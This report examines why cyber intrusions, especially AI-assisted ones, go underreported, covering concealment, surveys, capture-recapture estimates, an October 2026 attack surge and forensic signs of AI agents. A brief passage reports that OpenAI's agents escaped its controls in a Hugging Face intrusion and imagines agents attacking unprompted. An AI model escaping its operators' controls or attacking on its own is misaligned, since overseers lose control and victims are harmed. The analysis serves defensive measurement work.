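When a notice does arrive, it may not explain how the attack happened. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that compiles breach notices, found that about 70% of those it collected in 2025 didn't. Early in the decade, most did. The omission is usually lawful because, as Schwarcz and colleagues point out, state laws require companies to disclose only limited information. Someone searching the 2025 notices for signs of AI would therefore learn nothing from about 70% of them. The rest often give only a category, such as "phishing" or "ransomware", that covers both human and AI attackers.

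### Public agencies

The head of a public agency needs political support, and the agency's opponents would use an intrusion against it. The agency has no share price to protect, though, and can't easily lose its customers to a competitor.

Between 2010 and 2013, intruders who probably worked for the Chinese government repeatedly broke into the network of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures Americans' bank deposits. They reached the computers of senior officials, including the agency's former chair. A July 2016 report by the staff of the House science committee relayed an allegation that the FDIC's chief information officer had told employees not to discuss the intrusion, because the news might endanger the Senate's confirmation of Martin Gruenberg as the next chair. A company's chief executive may similarly want to keep an attack quiet until a merger closes.

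The committee relied heavily on a 2013 memo by the FDIC's inspector general. Inspectors general are watchdogs within US federal agencies who can demand an agency's records and who report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Companies' internal auditors don't report to a legislature. In early 2016 the FDIC's inspector general also found that the agency should have told Congress about a departing employee who had left with sensitive data on a portable drive. The FDIC had decided that the loss was not a "major incident", but it reported that case and several similar ones after the inspector general disagreed. Inspectors general can embarrass an agency in this way only if their jobs are secure, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

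US agencies must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days, but, as with the SEC's four-day deadline, the count begins only when the agency judges the incident to be major. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, learned in February 2025 that someone was using an administrator's account to read its staff's email. Later that month it announced that the incident affected a limited number of accounts and that it had seen no sign of an effect on the financial sector. In April it told Congress that the incident was major because the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. According to Bloomberg News, the intruders had been reading staff email since 2023. The February announcement may have honestly reflected what the agency knew, but anyone who relied on it would have classified the incident as minor.

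In October 2022, Britain's Electoral Commission detected intruders who had first got in during August 2021. They had access to copies of the electoral registers, with the names and addresses of about 40 million people. The Commission promptly informed the data protection regulator but didn't tell the public until August 2023, ten months after detecting the intrusion. It said it had needed to remove the intruders, assess the damage and improve its security first. It also considered that it had no duty to notify people individually, because names and addresses didn't in themselves pose a high risk to them. In 2024, the regulator reprimanded the Commission for weak passwords and for failing to install security updates, but didn't fine it.

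A government can also classify what it knows, which no company can do. If a foreign intelligence service is behind an intrusion, publishing how investigators recognised it could help that service avoid detection next time. An official who reveals the details may be committing a crime. Some of the best evidence about how states use AI agents is therefore likely to be in classified files, where governments can use it in their estimates but it can't be included in a public count.

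### Keeping it from the board

Concealment can start with employees who don't tell executives what they know. Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, announced in July 2020 that ransomware attackers had not taken donors' bank details or Social Security numbers. Within days, its technical and customer relations staff learned that the attackers had taken them. According to the SEC, which later penalised Blackbaud, nobody told the executives responsible for the company's disclosures. The company left the information out of its next quarterly report to investors.

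Two security companies have surveyed the industry about this kind of silence, and alarming figures help both sell their products. VikingCloud's *Nearly 80% of Cybersecurity Leaders Fear They Could Be the Target*, from September 2025, surveyed 200 cybersecurity professionals at director level or above in the United States, Britain and Ireland. In the past year, 48% said they had not reported a material incident to their executives or board, and 86% of this group had withheld more than one. When giving reasons, 44% cited fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or led to regulatory consequences, and 40% cited fear of a punitive response from their own leaders.

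The 48% figure is hard to reconcile with VikingCloud's finding that 59% of the companies had suffered a successful attack in the past year. In a sample of 200, 48% is 96 people and 59% is about 118 companies. If a material incident means a successful attack, about four in five of the security chiefs whose companies had one hid it from their leaders. It seems more likely that many respondents defined "material" more loosely than the SEC does. Lawyers raised further doubts in SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports*, noting that VikingCloud didn't give the companies' sizes or say whether the SEC's disclosure rules applied to them.

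Bitdefender has asked security staff whether they have been told to keep a breach confidential when they thought it should be reported. The share who said yes was 42% in Bitdefender (2023), 57.6% in its *Survey of 1,200 Security Professionals Finds Over Half Pressured to Stay Silent* (2025), and 55.2% in its *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Who the percentage covers | Result |
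|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, 2023 | Just over 400 people at companies with 1,000 or more employees; five European countries and the US | Everyone surveyed | 42% told to keep a breach quiet |
| Bitdefender, 2025 | 1,200 people at companies with 500 or more employees; four European countries, Singapore and the US | Everyone surveyed, as Bitdefender described it | 57.6% told to keep a breach quiet |
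| VikingCloud, 2025 | 200 directors or above; US, Britain and Ireland | Everyone surveyed | 48% did not tell executives or the board of a material incident |
| Bitdefender, 2026 | 1,201 people; same countries and company sizes as in 2025 | Those with an incident in the past 12 months | 55.2% told to keep a breach quiet |

The three Bitdefender figures that Sussman presents as a trend measure different things. The 2023 survey asked whether people had ever stayed silent about a breach they knew they should report, or been told to, according to TechTarget's *42% of IT leaders told to maintain breach confidentiality*. That covers a whole career and combines two questions, though Bitdefender reported separately that 30% had actually kept a breach quiet. The 2026 figure covers only people whose organization had an incident in the past year, which Sussman puts at roughly half the sample. So about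 330 people, or 28% of everyone surveyed, said they had been told to stay silent. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported the result as 55% of workers, which makes the practice look twice as common.

The choice of countries also affects the comparison. Singapore replaced Spain after 2023 and had the highest figure in 2025, 75.7%. Without Singapore, the 2025 average would have been about 54%. France's figure rose from 35.4% in 2025 to just under half in 2026, too large a jump to reflect a change in corporate culture within a year.

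An instruction to keep quiet doesn't prove that the company failed to report the breach, either. Incident responders routinely tell staff not to discuss an ongoing attack, and an engineer may never learn that the legal department notified a regulator. The respondents also judged for themselves what the law required. Even so, if only a quarter of those 330 people were right that their employer hid a reportable breach, that would be more than 80 cases in a sample of 1,201. The surveys are good evidence that pressure to stay silent is common, but they don't measure its growth well.

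### When silence protects people

Some delay is useful because a public announcement can prompt an attacker to destroy evidence or move deeper into the network, and can alert other criminals to a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed. Police may also want time to trace the attacker, and most American breach laws let a company postpone notifying the people affected if law enforcement asks. The Electoral Commission gave similar reasons for its ten-month delay, which was a long time to fix an email server.

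The British government kept a data leak secret for nearly two years on the grounds that publicity would endanger the people whose details were exposed, and an agency could give the same reason for concealing an intrusion. In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. It feared that the Taliban would use the list to find and kill people, and a court banned anyone from reporting the leak or the ban itself. The ban lasted until July 2025, while the government secretly brought thousands of Afghans to Britain. A review for the ministry later concluded that the list was unlikely to have added much to the danger most of those people already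 faced.

The ministry's fear was reasonable when it asked for the ban, but the secrecy kept Parliament and the press from asking whether the fear was still reasonable a year later. When an organization conceals an incident to protect people, outsiders cannot check whether those people are in danger.

These are mostly arguments against telling the public. They are much weaker as arguments against telling a government body that can keep a secret, since a confidential report doesn't warn the attacker. Yahoo could have told the authorities everything its security team knew in 2014 without telling its users. A company that wants to protect a police investigation could also report confidentially, because the police already know about the intrusion.

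### What happens to evidence of AI use

Some of these methods keep the evidence from the public without destroying it. Uber's staff learned the hackers' real names, and a company that did the same today could ask them which AI tools they had used. When a company leaves the cause out of a notice, or an agency classifies its findings, the details stay in its files, where a regulator or an inspector general may be able to get them later. Delaying a notice also leaves the evidence intact, but the case may be counted in the wrong year. If notices typically arrive nine months after an intrusion, a wave of AI-run attacks in autumn 2026 would mostly show up in the figures for 2027.

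An organization that ends an investigation early can permanently lose the evidence. Investigators may need detailed records of which commands ran and when to tell a fast human intruder from an AI agent, and systems soon overwrite such logs. A company that pays for a decryption key can restore its files without learning how the attacker got in, let alone whether the attacker was a person. CISA's proposed duty to preserve logs wouldn't help, because it would cover only incidents that companies report.

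A company can lose evidence that AI was involved in an intrusion because no one writes it down. Suppose an investigator says on a call that the intrusion looked like the work of an AI agent, because the intruder tried hundreds of passwords and rewrote its own tools within minutes. The lawyer on the call needs to know whose data got out and which states require a notification letter, so the remark about AI is never recorded. If CISA asks the company a year later whether AI was involved, the investigator may have changed jobs, and the company can truthfully answer that it has no record of it.

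## How many intrusions go unreported?

Researchers can't count unreported intrusions directly, but they can take attacks recorded elsewhere, such as by the attacker, an insurer or an incident responder, and check how many were also reported to an official body. The best-known figure from this method is that 20% of the Hive ransomware group's victims reported the attack. Each kind of record covers some victims better than others, so a rate calculated from one may not apply to victims in general.

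### Records that attackers leave

In July 2022 FBI agents in Tampa secretly gained access to the control panel that Hive used to run its attacks. Over the next seven months the FBI identified Hive's victims and offered decryption keys to more than 1,300 of them in many countries. When the FBI and its partners seized Hive's servers in January 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray said that only about 20% of the victims had "reported potential issues to law enforcement", according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023). If Wray meant those 1,300 victims, more than 1,000 had not reported.

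Hive's records are unusually good evidence because victims had no say in whether they appeared in them. The 20% reporting rate may still be too low. The FBI sometimes reached victims before they had time to report, and they then had little reason to do so. The FBI may also have missed reports to foreign police. Kochman's *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push* (2023) says the 20% covers victims worldwide, so it isn't an American reporting rate, although Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) describes most of the victims as US schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

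For intrusions in general, a 20% reporting rate is more likely to be too high than too low. Ransomware attackers demand payment, so nearly every Hive victim knew about the attack. Spies make no such demand, so a company may never notice their intrusion and therefore can't report it.

Leak sites, where many ransomware groups name victims that refuse to pay, offer a way to estimate the reporting rate. A researcher can take the names from one state, search for each in the attorney general's published breach notices, and calculate the share that appear. This estimate tends to be too high because it leaves out victims that paid for silence, which are probably the least likely to have reported. Other errors lower the estimate, since gangs sometimes invent victims or repost old data, and some real victims lost no personal data and had nobody to notify.

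Investigators can trace ransom payments because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger called a blockchain. Chainalysis, a company that analyses these ledgers, identifies addresses that belong to ransomware groups and adds up the payments they receive. It first estimated the 2023 total at $1.1 billion, then raised it to $1.25 billion a year later as it identified more addresses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $59.6 million in ransomware losses for 2023, less than 5% of the revised total. Even if only half of that total came from American victims, the FBI heard about less than 10% of what they paid.

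That comparison overstates underreporting, because some victims report an attack to the FBI without stating a loss. It also measures money, so one unreported payment of $20 million outweighs hundreds of small ones that victims did report. The upward revision affects how trends look, because figures for the most recent months will always be too low.

### Asking a random sample

Surveys can reach victims that are not on any list. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), the latest edition of a regular British government survey, covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. In the previous 12 months, 43% of the businesses and 28% of the charities had identified a breach or attack. Of those, 40% of the businesses and 36% of the charities had reported their most disruptive breach or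 attack to someone outside the organization.

The 40% is twice the Hive figure, but "somebody outside" includes the company that looks after the victim's computers. Of roughly 970 businesses that could discuss a particular breach, only 204 had told anyone else. Of those 204, 26% had told their bank or card company, 9% had told Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting service, 6% the police and 2% the data protection regulator. The percentages for all official bodies add up to at most 36%, or about 73 businesses, so perhaps 8% of businesses reported their worst breach to the authorities. This figure is rough because DSIT weights its percentages to represent all British businesses but does not weight the counts.

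That figure doesn't measure how often businesses report intrusions, though, because most of the incidents were phishing (fraudulent emails and websites), and many of these attempts never gave anyone access to a network. Phishing was the only kind of incident that 51% of the affected businesses had experienced. Among businesses that didn't report, 72% said the incident wasn't significant enough, which is often a fair judgment about a deleted phishing email. Another 10% didn't know whom to tell. About 1% of businesses, or some 20 in the sample, had suffered ransomware, which is far too few to estimate how often businesses report it.

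The survey also leaves out attacks that victims didn't notice or didn't want to mention to an interviewer. It excludes sole traders and most public bodies, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*.

Among businesses that reported externally, the share that told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) fell from 4% to less than 0.5% in a year. In a group of 204, that would be a fall from about eight businesses to one or none. Chance may explain part of the fall, but an agency can hear about far fewer attacks even when the number of attacks stays the same.

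DSIT's figures also suggest that insurers would hear about incidents from roughly a quarter of businesses, since about 47% had some cyber insurance and around half of those said they would tell their insurer. Insurers would pay even fewer claims, because the typical business put the cost of its worst incident at £0. Claims are better evidence about expensive attacks on insured companies, where the insurer has paid for an investigation and holds a record of the loss.

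For ransomware, 20% is a reasonable working figure for the reporting rate, though it is based on one ransomware group's victims from several years ago. Nobody has a comparable figure for less conspicuous intrusions, but their reporting rate is presumably lower.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate the number of intrusions if two organizations keep separate lists of victims. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

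Suppose an agency received 400 reports last year, incident responders handled 250 cases, and 50 intrusions are on both lists. The agency therefore heard about 50 of the responders' 250 cases, or 20%. If it heard about the same share of all intrusions, its 400 reports are 20% of the total:

total ≈ 400 × 250 / 50 = 2,000

The two lists together contain 600 different intrusions (400 + 250 − 50), so about 1,400 are on neither. With 50 matches, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 1,500 to 2,400. The Hive figure comes from the first half of the same calculation, with the gang's records in place of the responders' list.

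The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an intrusion's chance of being on the other. Real lists usually aren't independent. A large company with lawyers and an insurer is more likely both to hire a responder and to report, while a small firm with neither may do nothing. The responder may also advise its client to report. For both reasons, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low.

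The error can be large. Suppose the true total is 5,500 intrusions:

| | Intrusions | Reported to the agency | Handled by a responder | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large organizations | 500 | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 45 |
| Small organizations | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 100 (2%) | 5 |
| All | 5,500 | 400 | 250 | 50 |

The lists are independent within each row, since 30% of 150 is 45 and 5% of 100 is 5. But the bottom row has the same figures as before (400, 250 and 50), so the formula still gives 2,000. The agency would believe it hears about 20% of intrusions when it actually hears about 7%.

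A researcher who knew each victim's size could do the calculation separately for each row, which gives the correct 500 and 5,000. The result would be less precise, though, because the figure for small organizations would depend on five matches, and a sixth would cut it from 5,000 to about 4,200. A third list, such as the names on leak sites, would help show whether two of the lists overlap too much, although it couldn't rule out a cause that affects all three.

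The estimate can also be too high. This happens if victims go to the police because they can't afford a responder, since fewer victims then appear on both lists. It also happens if the researcher misses matches, for example because one list records a parent company and the other its subsidiary. Missing ten of the 50 matches would raise the estimate from 2,000 to 2,500. The lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an intrusion.

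A steady bias would still leave the trend visible, but a sudden wave of attacks can change who reports and who gets a responder.

### What incident responders saw in October 2026

Security professionals call October 2026 "Black October" because of a series of large breaches that many of them attribute to AI tools. Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms what they had seen, and most reported sharp increases, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

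| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | October 2025 | Tripled |
| Cisco | Incidents | Its 2026 average | More than doubled |
| Kroll | Incidents | Same period in 2025 | Up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period | Up about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Same period in 2025 | Up 60% |
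| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 41%; severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Same period in 2025 | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat; billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |
| GuidePoint | Calls for response teams from regular customers | Not stated | Fivefold |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated | Threefold |

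Among the 11 firms that gave a figure for attacks, incidents or cases, the median increase was about two-thirds. The median gives a small consultancy the same weight as Cisco, and the firms don't share a definition of an incident. A firm that signed up 40% more customers over the year would see about 40% more incidents even if the risk to each customer stayed the same. All of these firms sell protection against the attacks they were describing.

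The exceptions, Sophos and Huntress, make the survey more believable because they had the same commercial reasons as the other firms to report a surge. Their customers may have differed from the other firms', or attackers may have concentrated on particular industries and software. Sophos's extra hours could mean that each case took longer, or that its staff were close to their limit, in which case a flat count would be a poor measure of demand.

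Rapid7 vice president Christiaan Beek told Reuters that lower-level intrusions were spiking while severe ones stayed level, and he was wary of claims that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If other firms had the same experience, the total number of intrusions would rise sharply, but the number reported under a law like CIRCIA, which covers only incidents with a substantial impact, could barely increase even with the law in full force.

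### Official counts of the surge

Japan has the most detailed official figures. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, first published preliminary monthly totals that autumn, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a short paper on recent data leaks through unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
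| April | 166 | 5.5 | 3% |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 19% |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 24% |

The daily rate of reports was about five times as high in early October as in September. There were only 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year, according to the Nippon.com article *Double Trouble* (2026).

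It is hard to believe that more reporting explains the whole increase. If Japanese organizations had reported one intrusion in five in September and every one in October, the total would have risen fivefold with no extra attacks. But nearly every company that had stayed silent would have had to start reporting within two weeks, even though the law already required them to report. Publicity may have led some companies to check their logs and find older intrusions, which would then count as October reports.

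Double counting is a more serious problem. The Personal Information Protection Commission notes that when a company hires a contractor to handle personal data, both may report the same event. An attack on one cloud provider can produce a report from every customer. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that attackers hit KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, on 13 November, and that the resulting breaches affected about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, the attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. MM Research Institute, a research firm cited in the article, counted 52 breaches at business cloud services in November, after fewer than ten a month until the summer.

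The Japanese total also leaves out some intrusions. Financial and telecommunications companies report through other authorities, so the true scale could be larger, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). For example, Sony Life Insurance announced a possible breach in late October, but insurers' reports wouldn't normally appear in the table. A separate count of leaks announced by listed companies and their subsidiaries also reached a record between January and October, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026). The two counts share many victims, so they aren't independent evidence.

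On 24 November, Britain's national cyber agency, the NCSC, said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, and that organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Britain has no count for the autumn. Three weeks before the statement, officials were warning of a surge, but experts had "not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

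The two statements are easier to reconcile if the evidence took weeks to arrive. The earlier one accompanied the agency's annual review, which covers September 2025 to August 2026 (NCSC, 2026) and so ends just before the rise began. Its lessons come from 337 incidents (NCSC, *7 things we learned*, 2026). For comparison, DSIT estimates that about 3% of British businesses, or some 40,000, experience a cybercrime other than phishing each year. Many of those crimes are too small to concern a national agency, but the gap shows that we can learn little about ordinary intrusions from the agency's caseload.

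The American government has published even less about the number of attacks. On 21 October CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the newly discovered flaws in PHP. By 26 October it had added them to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are using, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. An entry in the catalogue shows that attackers have exploited a flaw, but not how many times. The FBI's warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX, the offensive AI tool, doesn't show how many attacks there were either. The FBI's complaint centre normally publishes annual totals the following spring.

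These sources make a real rise in intrusions very likely. Japanese companies and most of the responders saw increases at the same time, and the responders' figures don't depend on anyone obeying a reporting law. The size of the rise is much less certain. Responders saw an increase of two-thirds, while Japanese reports rose fivefold. Both figures could be accurate if Japan was hit harder than other countries, if single attacks on suppliers led to many reports there, or if the responders had no staff left to take more cases.

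### When responders turn victims away

The last explanation has some direct support. Sygnia, an Israeli company, had no capacity left by 29 October, when an Asian client reported a breach. An American firm facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies also asked for help that day, and Sygnia refused them all. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that it had turned away as many victims that day as it had from January to June. Palo Alto Networks described "an acute capacity crunch across the broader industry".

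Once an incident response firm is at capacity, its caseload depends on how many staff it has. Requests for help are a better guide to demand, but a victim that one firm turns away will call another. If every victim has to call three firms, requests triple while the number of victims stays the same. Such repeat calls could inflate figures like Wiz's, though they matter less for GuidePoint, which counted calls from regular customers.

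A victim without a responder may restore its systems from backups and never learn how the intruder got in or what the intruder copied. If it finds a responder later, it may report weeks late, after some of the logs have expired. If it reports on time, its report may contain little information. The Japanese table may already show this, since the share of reports in which the number of people affected was unknown rose from 3% in April to 24% in October. The table uses preliminary reports, so some of the missing numbers will be filled in later, and customers of a hacked supplier often have to wait for the supplier's findings. But a victim that never establishes whether personal data was exposed may decide that it has nothing to report.

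Some victims will pay instead. According to Segal, the American firm that Sygnia turned away agreed to pay its attackers, but the gang replied that it was too busy to take the money and asked the firm to wait. Such an attack would appear late even in a count of ransom payments.

A shortage of responders can also distort a capture-recapture estimate. In the earlier example, the agency received 400 reports out of 2,000 intrusions. Suppose intrusions double to 4,000 while responders can still handle only 250. If victims still report 20% of the time, with or without a responder, the agency receives 800 reports, 50 of them from the responders' clients. The estimate is then 800 × 250 / 50 = 4,000, which is still accurate.

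But responders with too many callers will probably serve customers with existing contracts first, and those customers tend to be well-organized companies that report more often. Suppose 75 of the 250 victims with a responder report (30%), but only 375 of the other 3,750 do (10%). The agency then receives 450 reports, an eighth more than before. The formula gives 450 × 250 / 75, or 1,500 intrusions, so the agency would conclude that attacks had fallen by a quarter when they had doubled.

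## Can a victim tell that AI was used?

A victim can rarely be sure whether its attacker used AI. An AI agent's speed or the code it leaves behind may suggest that AI was used, but a skilled person with good scripts can leave similar traces. If the attacker only asked a chatbot for help beforehand, there may be no trace of it. Companies and researchers still confidently publish figures for AI-powered attacks, but the two best-known, 80% and 84% of ransomware attacks, are based more on labels and guesses than on forensic evidence.

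### What investigators may find

An investigator usually starts with logs, which record sign-ins, commands and network connections, with times. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because attackers have automated scanning and password guessing for decades. Speed combined with good judgment is stronger evidence. When a command fails, a simple script repeats it or stops, and a person may take several minutes to read the error message and try something else. An AI agent can try a sensible alternative within seconds, on twenty machines at once. Jadepuffer, an AI-driven threat that the security company NCC Group described in July 2026, can explore a network, steal passwords and data, and encrypt systems without a person controlling every step. It can also change its approach when something goes wrong, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help*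 (2026).

Some signs that defenders look for indicate only automation. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives perfectly regular sign-in attempts as an example of behaviour that persists when attackers modify an AI tool. Watching for these attempts is a good way to stop an attack, but a short script without AI would produce the same pattern.

An agent's mistakes may be more distinctive. The security company Check Point found that agents in the offensive AI tool ARTEX still fail and hallucinate successes, according to *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026). An agent that wrongly records a success might keep trying to use an account that doesn't exist, while a human attacker would soon notice the error.

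Code can also provide clues. Language models tend to write tidy programs with a comment explaining each step, which criminals seldom do. In 2024, HP researchers concluded, partly from such comments, that AI had probably helped write scripts that delivered malware to French speakers. But some human programmers write careful comments too, and compiling a program (turning it into instructions a computer can run directly) removes the comments.

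The strongest evidence on a victim's own machines is malware that contacts an AI model while it runs. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a program that sent written requests to a model online and ran the commands that came back. An investigator who obtains such a program can often read the requests, and network logs may show the connection. But finding the program doesn't prove that anyone attacked with it. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program did use AI, but it turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University and had not been used in an attack.

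Attackers also make security mistakes. Censys, an internet-scanning company, found 32 servers running ARTEX with folders that anyone could open, containing tools for different stages of an attack. If a folder like that holds the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, investigators can establish what the AI did far more reliably than from the victim's logs. But a victim learns what the AI did this way only if whoever finds the server identifies the attacker's targets and tells them.

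### What leaves no trace

The victim can't see the attacker's exchanges with a model, though the model's developer may be able to study them, as Anthropic's investigators do in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The victim may also be unable to examine the tool that directs the model. ARTEX, one such tool, runs on the attacker's server, so the victim won't find a copy on its own machines.

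This makes some reassuring statements hard to interpret. Malwarebytes, a security company, reported that "hands-on-keyboard intrusions still dominated" in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The phrase normally describes an intruder who issues commands live, rather than malware that follows a fixed program. An agent that issues commands one at a time could fall into the same category. Malwarebytes was probably right about 2025, the year of the first confirmed attacks orchestrated by AI, but the category will become less useful as agents become more common.

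The chance of recognising AI depends on how much of the work it did:

| Grade of AI use | Signs the victim may find | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Help with preparation | Unusually fluent or well-researched phishing emails | A good writer or a translation program |
| AI-written tools | Tidy code with many comments | A careful programmer, or code copied from a tutorial |
| Agent under a person's direction | Fast activity that adapts to errors on many machines; malware that contacts a model | A skilled team with good scripts, for the fast activity |
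| Agent that nobody ordered to attack | The same signs as for a directed agent | A person directing the agent |

The victim has almost no way to tell the last two grades apart, because they differ in what somebody told the agent to do. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could explain that its agents had escaped its controls because it was running them.

Defenders preparing for attacks may be more accurate if they assume that every attacker uses AI than if they look for evidence of it. Google's threat researchers warned in September 2026 that defenders should expect AI to play some role in attacks because so many groups had adopted it (Jones, 2026, *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*).

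Recognition rates also change as attackers and investigators learn. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 modified versions, and found agents that replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. A list of addresses from one attack may therefore fail to identify the next. Investigators may recognise one version of a tool in most cases, miss its successor for a month, and then learn to recognise that too. AI-assisted attacks would then appear to dip and recover even though their number stayed the same.

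### Asking the victims

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, surveyed 681 European professionals in 2026. *Europe firms in dark over AI cyberattacks, ISACA finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 35% could not say whether an AI-powered attack had hit their organization. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The respondents had some reason to be unsure, since 71% thought AI made phishing and other deception harder to detect and 38% reported declining trust in traditional detection methods.

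Other surveys produce much more definite answers. A Bitdefender study found that 59% of organizations had experienced AI-assisted social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money) in the past year, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Target Majority of Organizations, Study Finds*. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 65% of organizations hit by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective, according to Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026).

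Part of the gap arises because the surveys count different things. Social engineering includes failed attempts. A company with 5,000 employees has almost certainly received a phishing email written with a chatbot, so the true share of large companies targeted this way could be close to 100%. In that case, the 59% measures how many respondents noticed or assumed that AI was used. ISACA's respondents, asked about an "AI-powered cyberattack", may instead think of an agent breaking into the network, which is rarer and harder to confirm.

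The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Suppose that, of 100 security managers, 40 think an AI-powered attack has hit their organization, 25 think none has, and 35 don't know. A survey that includes "don't know" as an answer will report that 40% said yes. If the survey offers only "yes" and "no", and the unsure managers split in the same proportion as the others, about 62% will say yes. The managers know no more in the second survey, but readers may take its higher figure as evidence that more organizations were attacked.

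Proofpoint's result requires even more knowledge. To be sure that AI made an attack more effective, a victim would have to establish that the attacker used it and estimate how the attack would have gone without it. The survey covered 953 people, according to CISO Community's *AI-Powered Ransomware Makes Attackers More Successful, Survey* (2026), but asking more people wouldn't help if few of them could tell. People who have read months of news about AI attacks will tend to guess that AI was involved.

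In a smaller 2025 survey of about 110 security chiefs by Team8, a venture fund that invests in cybersecurity, nearly a quarter said their companies had experienced an AI-powered attack in the past year. Team8 thought the true number was probably higher because AI-enabled attacks are often hard to tell from human-led ones, according to Claims Journal. The Team8 and Bitdefender surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between this figure and Bitdefender's 59% can't be read as growth.

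### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

The April 2025 working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributes 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management wrote it with two employees of Safe Security, which sells an AI security product. An attack counted if the group behind it had that label, whether or not the attack itself used AI. If a member of the LockBit group had broken in with a bought password and done everything by hand, the attack would still have counted.

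The total of 2,811 is also misleading. The paper presents it as all the ransomware attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 column alone in its table of attacks by ten ransomware groups adds up to exactly 2,811. Leaving out two of the ten, Play and Medusa, gives 2,272. The 80.83% therefore appears to be eight groups' share of the 2024 attacks by ten large groups. The table's title describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

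The evidence for the labels is thin. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, the paper cites CISA advisories that never mention AI, according to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. For Akira, it cites a web page headed "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction that can't show what the group did in 2024. The source for FunkSec, research by Check Point, does describe a group that allegedly used AI. FunkSec accounted for 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, though both date from 2017 and spread by following fixed instructions.

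The data could support a ranking of ten ransomware groups by number of recorded attacks, but not an estimate of how often those groups used AI. News coverage made the claim even stronger. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) reported that artificial intelligence had "powered" the attacks, treating a label for the attacker as a description of each attack.

Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and MIT Sloan withdrew it after widespread criticism, according to TechRadar's *MIT Sloan forced to withdraw absolutely ridiculous paper*. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

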